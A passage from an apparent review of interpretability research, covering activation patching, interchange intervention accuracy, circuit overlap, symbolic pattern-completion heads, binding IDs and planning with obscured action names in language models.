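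The opposite can also happen. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes could read little about the count. This is another reason to treat a probe's failure as weak evidence.

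### Replacing activations

Activation patching tests whether the model uses an activation by replacing it. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, which it completes with "Rome".
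3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and word position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the replaced activation carried enough information to change it. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information may be elsewhere, so researchers usually repeat the third run across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

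Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting an activation from a prompt without the relevant information and checking whether a correct answer breaks. The two directions can give different results. If a model has two routes to an answer, restoring either one may bring the answer back, while breaking only one changes nothing.

A large change to a model's activations might disrupt the model regardless of what information the new activations carry. *Context Is King* (2026) controlled for this in a patching experiment by also inserting random numbers of the same overall size. The real patch changed the answer every time, while the random one changed it 14% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

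When the symbols are arbitrary, it matters even more which prompt the activation is copied from. An activation from another ABA prompt with the same symbols could carry over just the word to be repeated. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* therefore includes a control in which the other prompt follows the same rule with entirely different tokens. An activation that represents the rule should still help, while one that contains only the answer word should push the model towards the wrong word.

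A failed patch is weaker evidence than a successful one. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives three reasons a patch may fail when the behaviour is intact: the inserted values may not fit their new context, another circuit may do the same job, or the information may be spread over many activations. It recommends combining several tests. Patching should restore the behaviour, disabling the circuit should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and all this should hold on examples not used to find the circuit.

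### Interchange intervention accuracy

Patching can show that an activation affects a model's output without showing what it represents. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well the model's responses to patching match those of a specific algorithm.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with addition. Suppose we think a model adds two-digit numbers as children learn to, by carrying a one when the units add up to ten or more. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25, which makes 42, and 0 for 30 + 47. Using the second sum's carry in the first would give 32. The researcher finds the activations that supposedly hold the carry, copies them from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25, and checks whether the model also answers 32.

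More formally, let *b* be the input whose run the researcher changes and *s* the input that supplies the replacement. Let H(*b* ← *s*) be the algorithm's answer to *b* when one of its variables takes its value from *s*. Let M(*b* ← *s*) be the model's answer to *b* when the matching activations come from *s*. Then:

Interchange intervention accuracy = (number of pairs where M(*b* ← *s*) = H(*b* ← *s*)) ÷ (number of pairs tested)

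A system can get every answer right and still score below 100% on a test of how closely it matches a proposed algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that answers correctly on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, and each is tested on 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 tests. The network and the algorithm disagree on six of them. The score is therefore 26 ÷ 32 = 81.25%, so the network does not work in quite the same way as the algorithm.

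Something similar may be true of addition in real models. Llama 3.1 8B got 96% of the benchmark's two-digit sums right, but the best match that Mueller and colleagues found for the carry scored only 65%. They left out sums that the model got wrong, so mistakes in addition can't explain the gap. Either the model adds in some other way, or their methods didn't find the right activations.

Good pairs of inputs make competing hypotheses predict different answers. In multiple-choice questions, for instance, a model might first find the position of the right option and then look up its letter. Suppose the first question labels its options A, B, C and D, and the second labels them P, Q, R and S, with the correct answer in second place. Copying an activation from the second question into the first should make the model answer B if the activation represents the position, and Q if it contains the finished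 answer. On school science questions, the best match for the position scored 88% in Gemma 2 2B and 84% in Llama 3.1 8B, which is decent evidence of a step that works with any labels.

However, an average score can hide the fact that an explanation holds for only some prompts. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) examined how a model keeps track of which items in a prompt belong together, and tested the hypothesis that it finds the right group by its position. The researchers took 512 prompts that the model had answered correctly and swapped activations between pairs of them. The hypothesis held perfectly within some sets of prompts, mostly those where the group was near the start or end, but not across all of them.

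### Why the measurement itself needs new entities

Information about a variable is often spread over many neurons, so researchers need a way to translate between activations and the algorithm's variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) learns a rotation of the activations, which lets it patch a direction that combines many neurons. A rotation is a fairly simple translation, and more complicated ones can find almost any variable in the activations.

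In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, provided the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They tested this on Pythia models with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right completion is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose between them. With a flexible translation, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models whose parameters were still random, which had not learned this algorithm or anything else.

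The match no longer held when Sutter and colleagues fitted the translation on one set of names and tested it on another. The low score on the new names suggests that the translation had learned about particular names. New entities can therefore expose memorisation in the researcher's measuring tool as well as in the model. Simple translations can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues found that linear ones followed the model's own performance more closely during training, but still sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

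### A hypothetical case where the measurements disagree

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher writes 1,000 prompts such as "Ana lives in Lisbon and Ben lives in Oslo. Lisbon is in Portugal and Oslo is in Norway. Ana lives in the country of". She writes a second version of each prompt with Ana's and Ben's cities swapped, then copies the layer 15 activation at the final word from the second version into the first. If that activation encodes Ana's city, the model's answer should change from Portugal to Norway. She then repeats the experiment with invented people, cities and countries.

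| Hypothetical result | Familiar names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without patching | 96% | 94% |
| Answers that switch country after the patch | 90% | 12% |
| Answers that switch country after a random patch | 3% | 3% |

Accuracy hardly falls, so the model must have some way of using the facts in the prompt, but the activation in layer 15 has little effect on the answers about invented places. Layer 15 might pass a city to later layers that retrieve its country from memory. For an invented city, other components would have to find the country in the prompt. The result therefore doesn't show that the model reasons about Lisbon but only associates about Quenby. If anything, the familiar questions leave more room for memory, because the model learned in training that Oslo is in Norway and could answer without using the sentence that states it.

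She could test this with a prompt that falsely states that Lisbon is in Norway and Oslo is in Portugal. The patch for Oslo should then produce "Portugal" if the model is using the prompt and "Norway" if it is using memory.

There are also less interesting explanations. The model may need more layers to process invented names, in which case the same patch should work a few layers later. It may also have a backup route to the answer, in which case she would have to patch both routes at once. If a later patch changed 90% of the answers for both familiar and invented places, that activation would be a much better candidate for part of a general procedure.

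Her evidence so far counts against the claim that the activation in layer 15 is part of a procedure shared by both kinds of question. The model may still have a general procedure somewhere, and the 94% accuracy gives some support for this, though a collection of narrower rules could produce the same score.

### Problems with the names

Made-up words often split into more tokens than familiar ones. "Lisbon" might be one token and "Quenby" three, so the model has to combine the pieces before it can use the name, and a researcher can't simply copy activations from one name to the other position by position. *Context Is King* aligns names of different lengths from the last token backwards. Mueller and colleagues avoided the problem in their test with people's names by using only names that are a single token in every model they studied. To test generalisation, they also kept a private set with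 names and objects that did not appear in the public data.

A string with its own token is usually a common one, so a researcher who wants a single-token name may have to give an invented person an ordinary name such as Mark or Rose. The facts about this Mark are new, but the model may already associate the name with an age, a sex or a country.

New names can give hints too. An invented surname may sound Finnish or look like the name of a drug, and the previous work on athletes found that surnames can help a model guess the sport. It therefore helps to assign names to roles at random and repeat the test with different assignments. If "Zorl" is a city in half the prompts and a person in the other half, the sound of the word can't consistently favour the right answer.

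A small change to a familiar name can be enough to make it unfamiliar to a model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched Gemma 2 models for features that respond to entities the models know or don't know. One feature became active on "Michael Joordan" and on the altered titles of a film, "20 Angry Men", and a Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". Another was active on the correct versions. The features responded this way to basketball players, films, cities and songs, so they seem to track fairly generally whether the model recognises something.

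### What a model does with a name it doesn't recognise

Whether a model recognises a name can affect its answer even when it is able to do the reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with the name Michael Batkin, which it did not recognise. Outside its usual chat format, the model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When they asked about his sport in the chat format, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him.

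The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates these features, so refusing to answer seems to be this model's default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activation. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the refusal, and the model replies "Basketball".

To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features while the model was processing the question about Batkin. The model then named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes made the model respond with words such as "Hypothetical". The account is incomplete, though. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to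 be very strong compared with the features' normal activity.

A model can therefore refuse to answer even when its reasoning procedure is intact. While the model was preparing to apologise about Batkin, features related to sport were pushing it to name a sport, but the refusal pathway outweighed them. Suppose the prompt had stated that Batkin plays the same sport as Vex Orrin, who plays tennis. The model might combine these facts correctly and still apologise, because it produces only one answer and the unfamiliar name favours the apology. A researcher could test this by weakening the "can't answer" features and checking whether the model answers "tennis". It would have to answer "tennis" much more often than other sports, since the original experiment shows that removing a refusal can also produce a random guess.

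A false guess can also hide a correct reasoning step. Asked what equipment Batkin uses, a model that guesses he plays pickleball may answer "a paddle". The guess has no basis, but the step from the sport to its equipment is correct. Scoring only the final answer would count this as a failure to reason. It is better to ask which sport he plays as well, and check whether the equipment follows from that answer.

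Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest that a model might also fail these tests because it doesn't retrieve the facts it needs to combine. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The same change made certain heads that normally retrieve facts about an entity pay less attention to its name, even when the model knew the entity. The researchers were studying facts learned in training. If an unfamiliar name also weakens attention to facts in the prompt, even a model that can combine facts well could fail.

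Familiar names don't remove the problem completely. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues found that some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar to the model, although it lacked the answer. A test that compares familiar and invented entities therefore partly compares two settings of this recognition mechanism. Stating the facts in the prompt and using a model without chat training should reduce the difference, but researchers still need to check for it.

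### What overlapping circuits show

If a model uses one procedure for both familiar and invented entities, it seems reasonable to expect the circuits it uses for each to overlap. Researchers often measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no parts in common to 1 for identical circuits.

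High overlap between circuits is weak evidence of a shared procedure. Li and Subramani, who found that many circuits are not specific to their tasks, studied addition, Boolean logic, choosing the right name in a sentence, questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each part of the model mattered and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

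They measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit that was also in the task's circuit. They measured specificity as how much more accuracy a task lost when they disabled its own circuit than when they disabled the other tasks' circuits. The table gives the results for two ways of estimating a part's importance, EAP-IG and RelP. Both approximate activation patching without a separate run for every part.

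| Measure | Heads and whole MLP blocks (EAP-IG / RelP) | Single MLP neurons (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Specificity (extra accuracy lost) | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an index of only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

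Li and Subramani examined the 17 parts that all six circuits shared in Llama 3.2 3B. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which may do work that any task depends on. One of the three attention heads mainly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task was. These parts could belong to a general procedure for finding information, or the model could simply be unable to function without them. Addition was a partial exception, because disabling the parts found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

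A researcher who finds that the circuits for familiar and invented names overlap by 0.6 should also compare each circuit with the one for an unrelated task. If those overlaps are also about 0.6, the first result doesn't show whether the circuits for familiar and invented names share a procedure.

Low overlap isn't good evidence of different procedures either. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task where a model sees A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They divided the vocabulary of five Pythia models into four bands, from rare tokens to frequent ones, and added a mixed condition. They ran each condition three times in each model, extracting 75 circuits in total. Rare tokens are perhaps the closest thing to invented words in ordinary text.

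The circuits for rare and frequent tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one frequency band also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands also worked. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the search method was finding different but equivalent sets of connections, and that the model probably used the same mechanism for every band.

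They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to respond to two cues. With one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and with the other it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised link between tokens. In six models where direct tests had already shown that copying and memory used different components, the circuit methods found differences in both structure and function. This makes the negative result for rare and frequent tokens more convincing, although the study could have missed very small effects, or differences at the level of individual features and token positions.

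Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, even if the search selected only a few of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the selected connections. A circuit found with familiar names might therefore seem to work on invented names because the researcher has kept much more of the model than the circuit itself.

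### When several explanations fit

More than one mechanism can sometimes explain a perfect score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested networks small enough to search for many explanations. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Different algorithms also reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. These results are for small networks, but there is no obvious reason to expect larger ones to have fewer possible explanations.

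*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers shouldn't always expect a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists can describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and the best description depends on what they want to explain. This view is reasonable when two explanations describe the same process at different levels. It doesn't help when one explanation is a lookup table and the other is a general procedure, because the two predict different answers on new cases.

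Williams and colleagues also think that behaviour can narrow down the possible mechanisms more than interpretability researchers usually assume. They recommend studying unusual cases and patterns of failure as well as overall scores. For example, a model that finds a person by their position in the prompt should make more mistakes when the order changes, while one that finds them by name should make more mistakes when two names are similar. Researchers can test both predictions with invented people before examining any activations.

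## Do models have mechanisms that work on arbitrary symbols?

Language models often do well on tasks involving abstract symbols when the prompt includes a few examples. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* recounts that critics argued for decades that neural networks could not master such symbols. A collection of narrow rules could also produce good answers, so researchers have looked for the components responsible. They know most about a very simple task, completing a three-item pattern whose items have no meaning.

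### Three stages for completing a pattern

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could complete three-token patterns. Each prompt gave two complete examples of either ABA (the last token repeats the first) or ABB (the last token repeats the second), then the first two tokens of another pattern that followed the same rule. The tokens were chosen at random from the model's vocabulary, and no two patterns in a prompt shared a token. The model gave the right last token 95% of the time.

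Yang and colleagues proposed that it does this in three stages, each carried out by a different group of attention heads. The table shows what happens to two prompts at each stage.

| | ABA prompt | ABB prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First example | iac ilege iac | ilege iac iac |
| Second example | ptest yi ptest | yi ptest ptest |
| Unfinished pattern | ks ixe | ixe ks |
| Symbol abstraction heads (early layers) | The last item of each example matches the first, so its label is A | The last item of each example matches the second, so its label is B |
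| Symbolic induction heads (middle layers) | Both examples end in A, so the next label is A | Both examples end in B, so the next label is B |
| Retrieval heads (later layers) | A is the first item of the unfinished pattern: "ks" | B is the second item of the unfinished pattern: "ks" |

Symbol abstraction heads find a matching item by comparing tokens, but they copy mainly the item's position within its pattern. The resulting label means roughly "same as the first item" and depends very little on what the item was. This is possible because where a head reads from is separate from what it copies.

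Symbolic induction heads then predict the next label from the labels in the examples. They resemble ordinary induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. But an ordinary induction head has nothing to copy after "ks", because "ks" hasn't appeared before. The two kinds seem to be different heads, since a head's scores for the two kinds had a correlation of only 0.11. Finally, retrieval heads fetch the token that the predicted label points to.

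### Testing the stages

Both prompts in the table have the answer "ks", which makes them a good pair for activation patching. Copying an activation that contains the word "ks" from one run to the other would not change the answer. But if an activation in the ABB run contains the label B, inserting it into the ABA run should make the model answer "ixe", the second item of that prompt's unfinished pattern.

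Yang and colleagues scored each head by how far the patch moved the model towards the new answer:

Head's score = (score of "ixe" − score of "ks", after the patch) − (score of "ixe" − score of "ks", before the patch)

For example, if the model's output scores were 8 for "ixe" and 12 for "ks" before the patch, and 11 and 10 after it, the head's score would be (11 − 10) − (8 − 12) = 5. Patching at the last item of each example identified heads in early layers, and patching at the end of the prompt identified heads in middle layers. To find retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the two items of the unfinished pattern, which changed the answer word but not the label. This identified heads in later layers.

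Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers disabled low-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost every head in the model to get the same effect.

Yang and colleagues also trained a probe to tell ABA from ABB using one set of tokens and tested it on entirely different tokens. It was 98.6% accurate on the output of the symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% on that of the symbolic induction heads, so the labels are largely independent of the tokens. However, the heads' outputs also contained some information about which tokens were in the prompt. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model runs a symbolic procedure or only approximates one.

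They repeated the patching on 12 more models. All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were almost perfect at the task when given ten examples, and had all three types of head. The four GPT-2 models, which are older and smaller, did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tested what the examples contribute. Gemma 2 2B completed 17% of ABA patterns correctly after one example and 99% after ten. Copying the activations of the three groups of heads from a ten-example run into a one-example run raised accuracy to 88%. When the prompt contained only two tokens and no examples, patching 16 of the model's 208 heads made it follow the ABA rule 56% of the time, up from 1%. When the patch came from an ABB run, the same two tokens usually produced the ABB answer. Apparently, the model can already follow either rule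 without examples, using mechanisms whose signal the examples mostly strengthen.

The same experiments measured how much the signal depends on particular tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the symbolic induction heads brought one-example accuracy on ABA to 83% whether or not the two prompts shared tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, a patch from a prompt with different tokens had only 69% of the effect of a patch from one with the same tokens, and in Qwen 3 4B only 52%. The heads in those two models probably carry both a general signal and token-specific information.

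### Is repeating a symbol a kind of reasoning?

One obvious objection is that continuing "dax fep dax, wug blick" would show little reasoning ability in a person. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* concedes that the task amounts to a table with three columns and a copy operation. The model only has to detect which symbols are the same, and it doesn't draw a conclusion from premises.

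The objection is correct that the task requires little, but the task does isolate one property that matters, which is that the step depends on how the items are arranged and hardly at all on what they are. Shea's non-content-specific computation and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's bare inferential transitions both require this property. Neither a lookup table nor a set of associations between particular tokens can have it. So the result refutes the claim that language models can only associate one familiar item with another, but it's much weaker evidence about how they solve harder problems.

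Yang and colleagues tried two richer tasks on Llama 3.1 70B. In letter-string analogies, the model is given "i j k" changing to "i j l" and has to change "w x y" in the same way. In verbal analogies, it is given pairs of synonyms or antonyms and has to complete another pair. Accuracy ranged from 77% to 99%, and patching again showed heads of the three types in early, middle and later layers. For the letter strings, the model seems to retrieve the letter first and then use later MLP layers to move it one place along the alphabet. This combines a general procedure with a memorised sequence, much like the mixture in the question about Dallas.

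However, the tasks often relied on different heads. If the three tasks used the same heads, a head's score on one task should predict its score on another. Between verbal analogies and each of the other two tasks, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.36 for symbolic induction heads, close to zero for symbol abstraction heads, and slightly negative for retrieval heads. Even within verbal analogies, the heads that mattered for synonyms tended not to matter for antonyms (the correlation for symbolic induction heads was −0.63). The model may therefore use the same three stages for each relation but carry them out with partly different heads. This would be more general than a list of answers, but less general than a single reasoning procedure that accepts any relation.

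*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found something similar in a task where the content of the examples matters. Three models of three to four billion parameters were given up to twelve items sorted into two classes, sometimes with invented words as labels, and had to label a new item. Some heads worked like induction heads, but looked for an earlier item of the same class instead of an earlier copy of the same word. About two dozen others pushed against the most recent label. The same model can evidently contain a mechanism that can use made-up labels and another that reacts to something as superficial as recency.

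### How models keep track of who has what

Most reasoning about invented entities requires more than recognising repeated patterns. If a prompt says that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, the model has to keep track of who lives where. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that models do this by adding one "binding ID" to their activations for "Alice" and "France" and another to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's ID.

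They suggested that the ID is simply a vector, a list of numbers, added to the vector for the content:

- Activation at "France" = vector for France + country ID for the first pair
- Activation at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + country ID for the second pair

If so, a researcher can estimate the difference between the two IDs by averaging over many prompts with different names and countries. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the countries' IDs without changing the countries themselves. Feng and Steinhardt did this in LLaMA 30B and asked for the capital city of the country where each person lives. The model was at least 99% accurate before the swap, but afterwards it gave the original answer at most 3% of the time, so it now placed Alice in Bangkok. Swapping the people's IDs had the same effect. Swapping both the people's and the countries'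 IDs made them match again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same size had no effect.

The IDs also transferred between subjects. In prompts with three people, the researchers removed the original IDs, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%), and then inserted IDs estimated from other tasks. IDs from a task about fruit restored accuracy to 80%, those from a task about coloured shapes to 71%, and those from short biographies only to 47%, compared with 88% for IDs from the original task. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model the researchers tested from two families and became more reliable with size. In one question-answering task, however, the model seemed to attach the attribute directly to the entity, without an ID.

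A later paper, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), found that a small part of the activations mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and that this part is crucial to binding. An ID may therefore encode little more than "first" or "second". Such IDs would still work for any name, but errors would be more likely when a prompt has many entities or lists them in a confusing order.

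### Why some models learn symbols and others learn shortcuts

Nobody designed these mechanisms, so something in training must produce them. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) looked for the cause by training small networks from scratch. Each prompt had one complete ABA or ABB pattern and the first two items of another, and every item was an arbitrary token. Most of the networks were 12-layer transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2.

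To see whether a network represents the rule abstractly, Li and Webb swapped the role of the last item in the complete pattern. In an ABA pattern this item has role A, and in an ABB pattern it has role B. They averaged the activations at that position over 1,000 prompts for each rule, using the same tokens for both, so that the two averages differed only in the rule. Then they ran a new ABA prompt and changed the activation at that one position in every layer:

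**z**<sub>ℓ</sub> ← **z**<sub>ℓ</sub> − **e**<sub>A,ℓ</sub> + **e**<sub>B,ℓ</sub>

Here **z**<sub>ℓ</sub> is the residual stream at that position after layer ℓ, and **e**<sub>A,ℓ</sub> and **e**<sub>B,ℓ</sub> are the averages for ABA and ABB. For an ABB prompt, they swapped the two averages and left the text of the prompt unchanged.

Suppose the prompt is "tok49 tok13 tok49 tok7 tok22". The right answer is "tok7", and a network that relies on an abstract role should switch to "tok22" after the swap. The flip rate is the share of prompts where this happens:

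Flip rate = (number of prompts where the changed network gives the other rule's answer) ÷ (number of prompts tested)

A high flip rate means that one fixed change works across many prompts with fresh tokens. A low flip rate is harder to interpret. The network could still be applying a general rule by comparing the tokens somewhere else, and changing this position might then have little effect.

Li and Webb varied four aspects of the training data and measured the flip rate when each network first reached 95% accuracy.

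| What varied | Less diverse training | Flip rate | More diverse training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Number of tokens in the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules (vocabulary of 100) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Role-token bias | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The networks with very few training examples memorised them and failed on new prompts, so an ordinary test would have revealed this. Role-token bias, the more interesting case, is the share of the vocabulary that appears in only one role during training. At 100% bias, half of the tokens are always A and the other half are always B. A network can then identify the rule from the last item of the pattern, without comparing it with the others.

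With this shortcut, accuracy on new prompts of the usual kind stayed near its ceiling at 100% bias, while the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero. Someone looking only at the test scores would have concluded that all these networks had learned the same thing.

The comparison is not fully direct, because Li and Webb measured these flip rates on prompts that reversed the tokens' usual roles, but measured the near-perfect accuracy on prompts that kept them. The averages for the swap also came from prompts with the usual roles, so some of the fall may reflect a change that doesn't carry over to the reversed prompts. But accuracy on the reversed prompts supports the same conclusion. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained at 100% bias could not solve them. Networks with a larger vocabulary solved them at every level of bias, perhaps because learning a separate association for each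 of thousands of tokens is harder than learning to compare them. A behavioural test can therefore detect the shortcut, as long as it breaks the link between tokens and roles.

### The late change, and networks without attention

A network's method can also change after its accuracy has stopped improving. Li and Webb found that networks trained with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens and no role-token bias first solved the task with a low flip rate. When training continued long after that, the flip rate rose sharply. For the 12-layer transformer with 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as long as reaching 95% accuracy. Researchers call a similar delayed shift from memorising to generalising "grokking". Here, though, the network already answered new prompts correctly, so the change would not have shown in its answers.

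A much smaller transformer, with two layers and about half a million parameters, skipped the early phase. It took longer to reach the accuracy threshold, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. Limited capacity evidently doesn't favour general procedures in every task, since Johnston and colleagues found that with fictional profiles, small models used up their capacity on memorised answers and never learned to combine facts.

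The researchers also tested whether the result depends on the transformer architecture. They removed three features that might help with symbols: using the same multilayer perceptron (MLP) parameters at every position, having separate parts of a head for matching and copying, and comparing tokens by multiplying their vectors. Flip rates stayed at 100% for two of these networks and averaged about 90% for the one that compared tokens differently. They then trained plain MLPs, which have no attention and receive the whole prompt as one vector. All five runs reached a flip rate of 100%. The MLPs needed roughly 40,000 training steps to reach their best accuracy, twice as many as the transformer, and they took the same shortcuts when the data had a small vocabulary and a strong bias.

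Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that nothing in a neural network's design guarantees systematicity. Li and Webb's results suggest that this is correct, since the same transformer can learn either an abstract rule or a shortcut. But varied data reliably produced the abstract rule, even in a design with few features that favour it. Exactly how the perceptrons implement the rule remains unknown.

Diversity also affected binding. In a task with two entities and their attributes, the flip rate for binding IDs fell from 100% to 44% as role-token bias rose from zero to 100%. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with larger vocabularies.

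Large language models may not have learned their symbolic mechanisms in the same way as the small transformers, which developed symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. The small transformers applied the rule by gradually rotating the activations at the end of the prompt until the correct item was in the place where the network reads its output. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads need more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies in order to develop, but they haven't tested this.

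Ordinary text also differs from their data in a way that makes predictions difficult. Its enormous vocabulary should encourage abstract rules, but many words have a usual role, which resembles role-token bias. "Lisbon" is nearly always a place and "Ana" nearly always a person, so a model could learn a procedure that depends on these usual roles and still do well on most text. Assigning invented names to roles at random would help reveal whether a model does this.

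### Planning with obscured names

Planning puzzles are closer to what people usually mean by reasoning. In BlocksWorld, a standard test of planning, a model has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. Mystery BlocksWorld keeps the rules but replaces the words. "Pick up" might become "attack" and "put down" might become "succumb", so the model has to work out what each action does from the stated rules.

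Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied QwQ-32B, an open model trained to write long chains of thought. It solved 96% of 300 ordinary puzzles and 35% of the same puzzles with the first set of replacement words. GPT-4.1's score fell from 92% to 18%. QwQ typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens before correctly answering a puzzle with replacement words.

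QwQ solved only 5% of the puzzles when the actions had gardening names, such as "plant" and "harvest", but 48% with an unrelated set that included "whisper" and "entangle". Words that already form a coherent story seem harder to reinterpret. It solved 29% with nonsense words such as "flixate", so misleading meanings can't be the whole difficulty.

QwQ scored 65% with one set of random letter strings because it identified the puzzle as BlocksWorld and translated the strings back into the usual actions, finishing in about 2,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some version of the obscured puzzle was in its training data, and they left this set out of their analysis of activations.

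For the other sets, they recorded the activations wherever an action's name appeared in the chain of thought. They subtracted the average over all the actions to isolate what was distinctive about each one, then compared the resulting vectors between sets of names. As the reasoning went on, the vector for "attack" became more like the vectors for the names that meant "pick up" in the other sets, and less like those for different actions. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. The vectors also came to resemble those from ordinary BlocksWorld. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these changing activations fluid reasoning representations.

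The change seems real, but it doesn't by itself explain success. A version of Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output showed the same convergence but solved only 8% of the obscured puzzles. The convergence also appeared when the researchers had QwQ's base model, which lacked the extra reasoning training, read QwQ's chains of thought. They conclude that most language models can adapt words in this way, and that reasoning models benefit because they write enough text for it to happen.

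To test whether the new vectors help, Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted them early in the chain of thought, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. They mixed two parts of the original activation with one part of a vector taken from later in successful attempts, then rescaled the result to the original size. Vectors averaged over all the sets of names worked best, which fits the idea that each action has an abstract meaning. In the most responsive set, accuracy rose from 33% to 44%.

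However, that figure comes from the best of four layers. For a fixed layer, the statistically significant average gains were only 1.4 to 1.8 extra puzzles per hundred. Only three of the eight combinations of layer and vector reached significance, and none would have done so after a standard correction for running eight tests. Random vectors gave no improvement in the same middle layer, but they did in early layers, probably by weakening the words' original meanings.

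Other interventions gave similar results. Removing the adapted vectors lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points more than removing mismatched ones. Replacing each action's activations with that action's average across the sets of names worked better than using another action's average, but QwQ stayed reasonably accurate even when every action received the same vector. In a smaller exploratory test, adding mismatched vectors in later layers helped about as much as adding the right ones. QwQ can probably recover much of the missing information from the rules and its own earlier text, so any single change to its activations would be a weak test of how it plans.

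## Do models chain familiar facts through an intermediate step?

In pattern and planning puzzles, the prompt contains the rules. Everyday questions usually also require facts from memory, and a model can often answer them either by combining facts or by using a shortcut. In the sentence about Dallas, only the two-step route to "Austin" requires the model to identify Texas, so researchers can look for a representation of Texas inside the model, replace it and see whether the answer changes.

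### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

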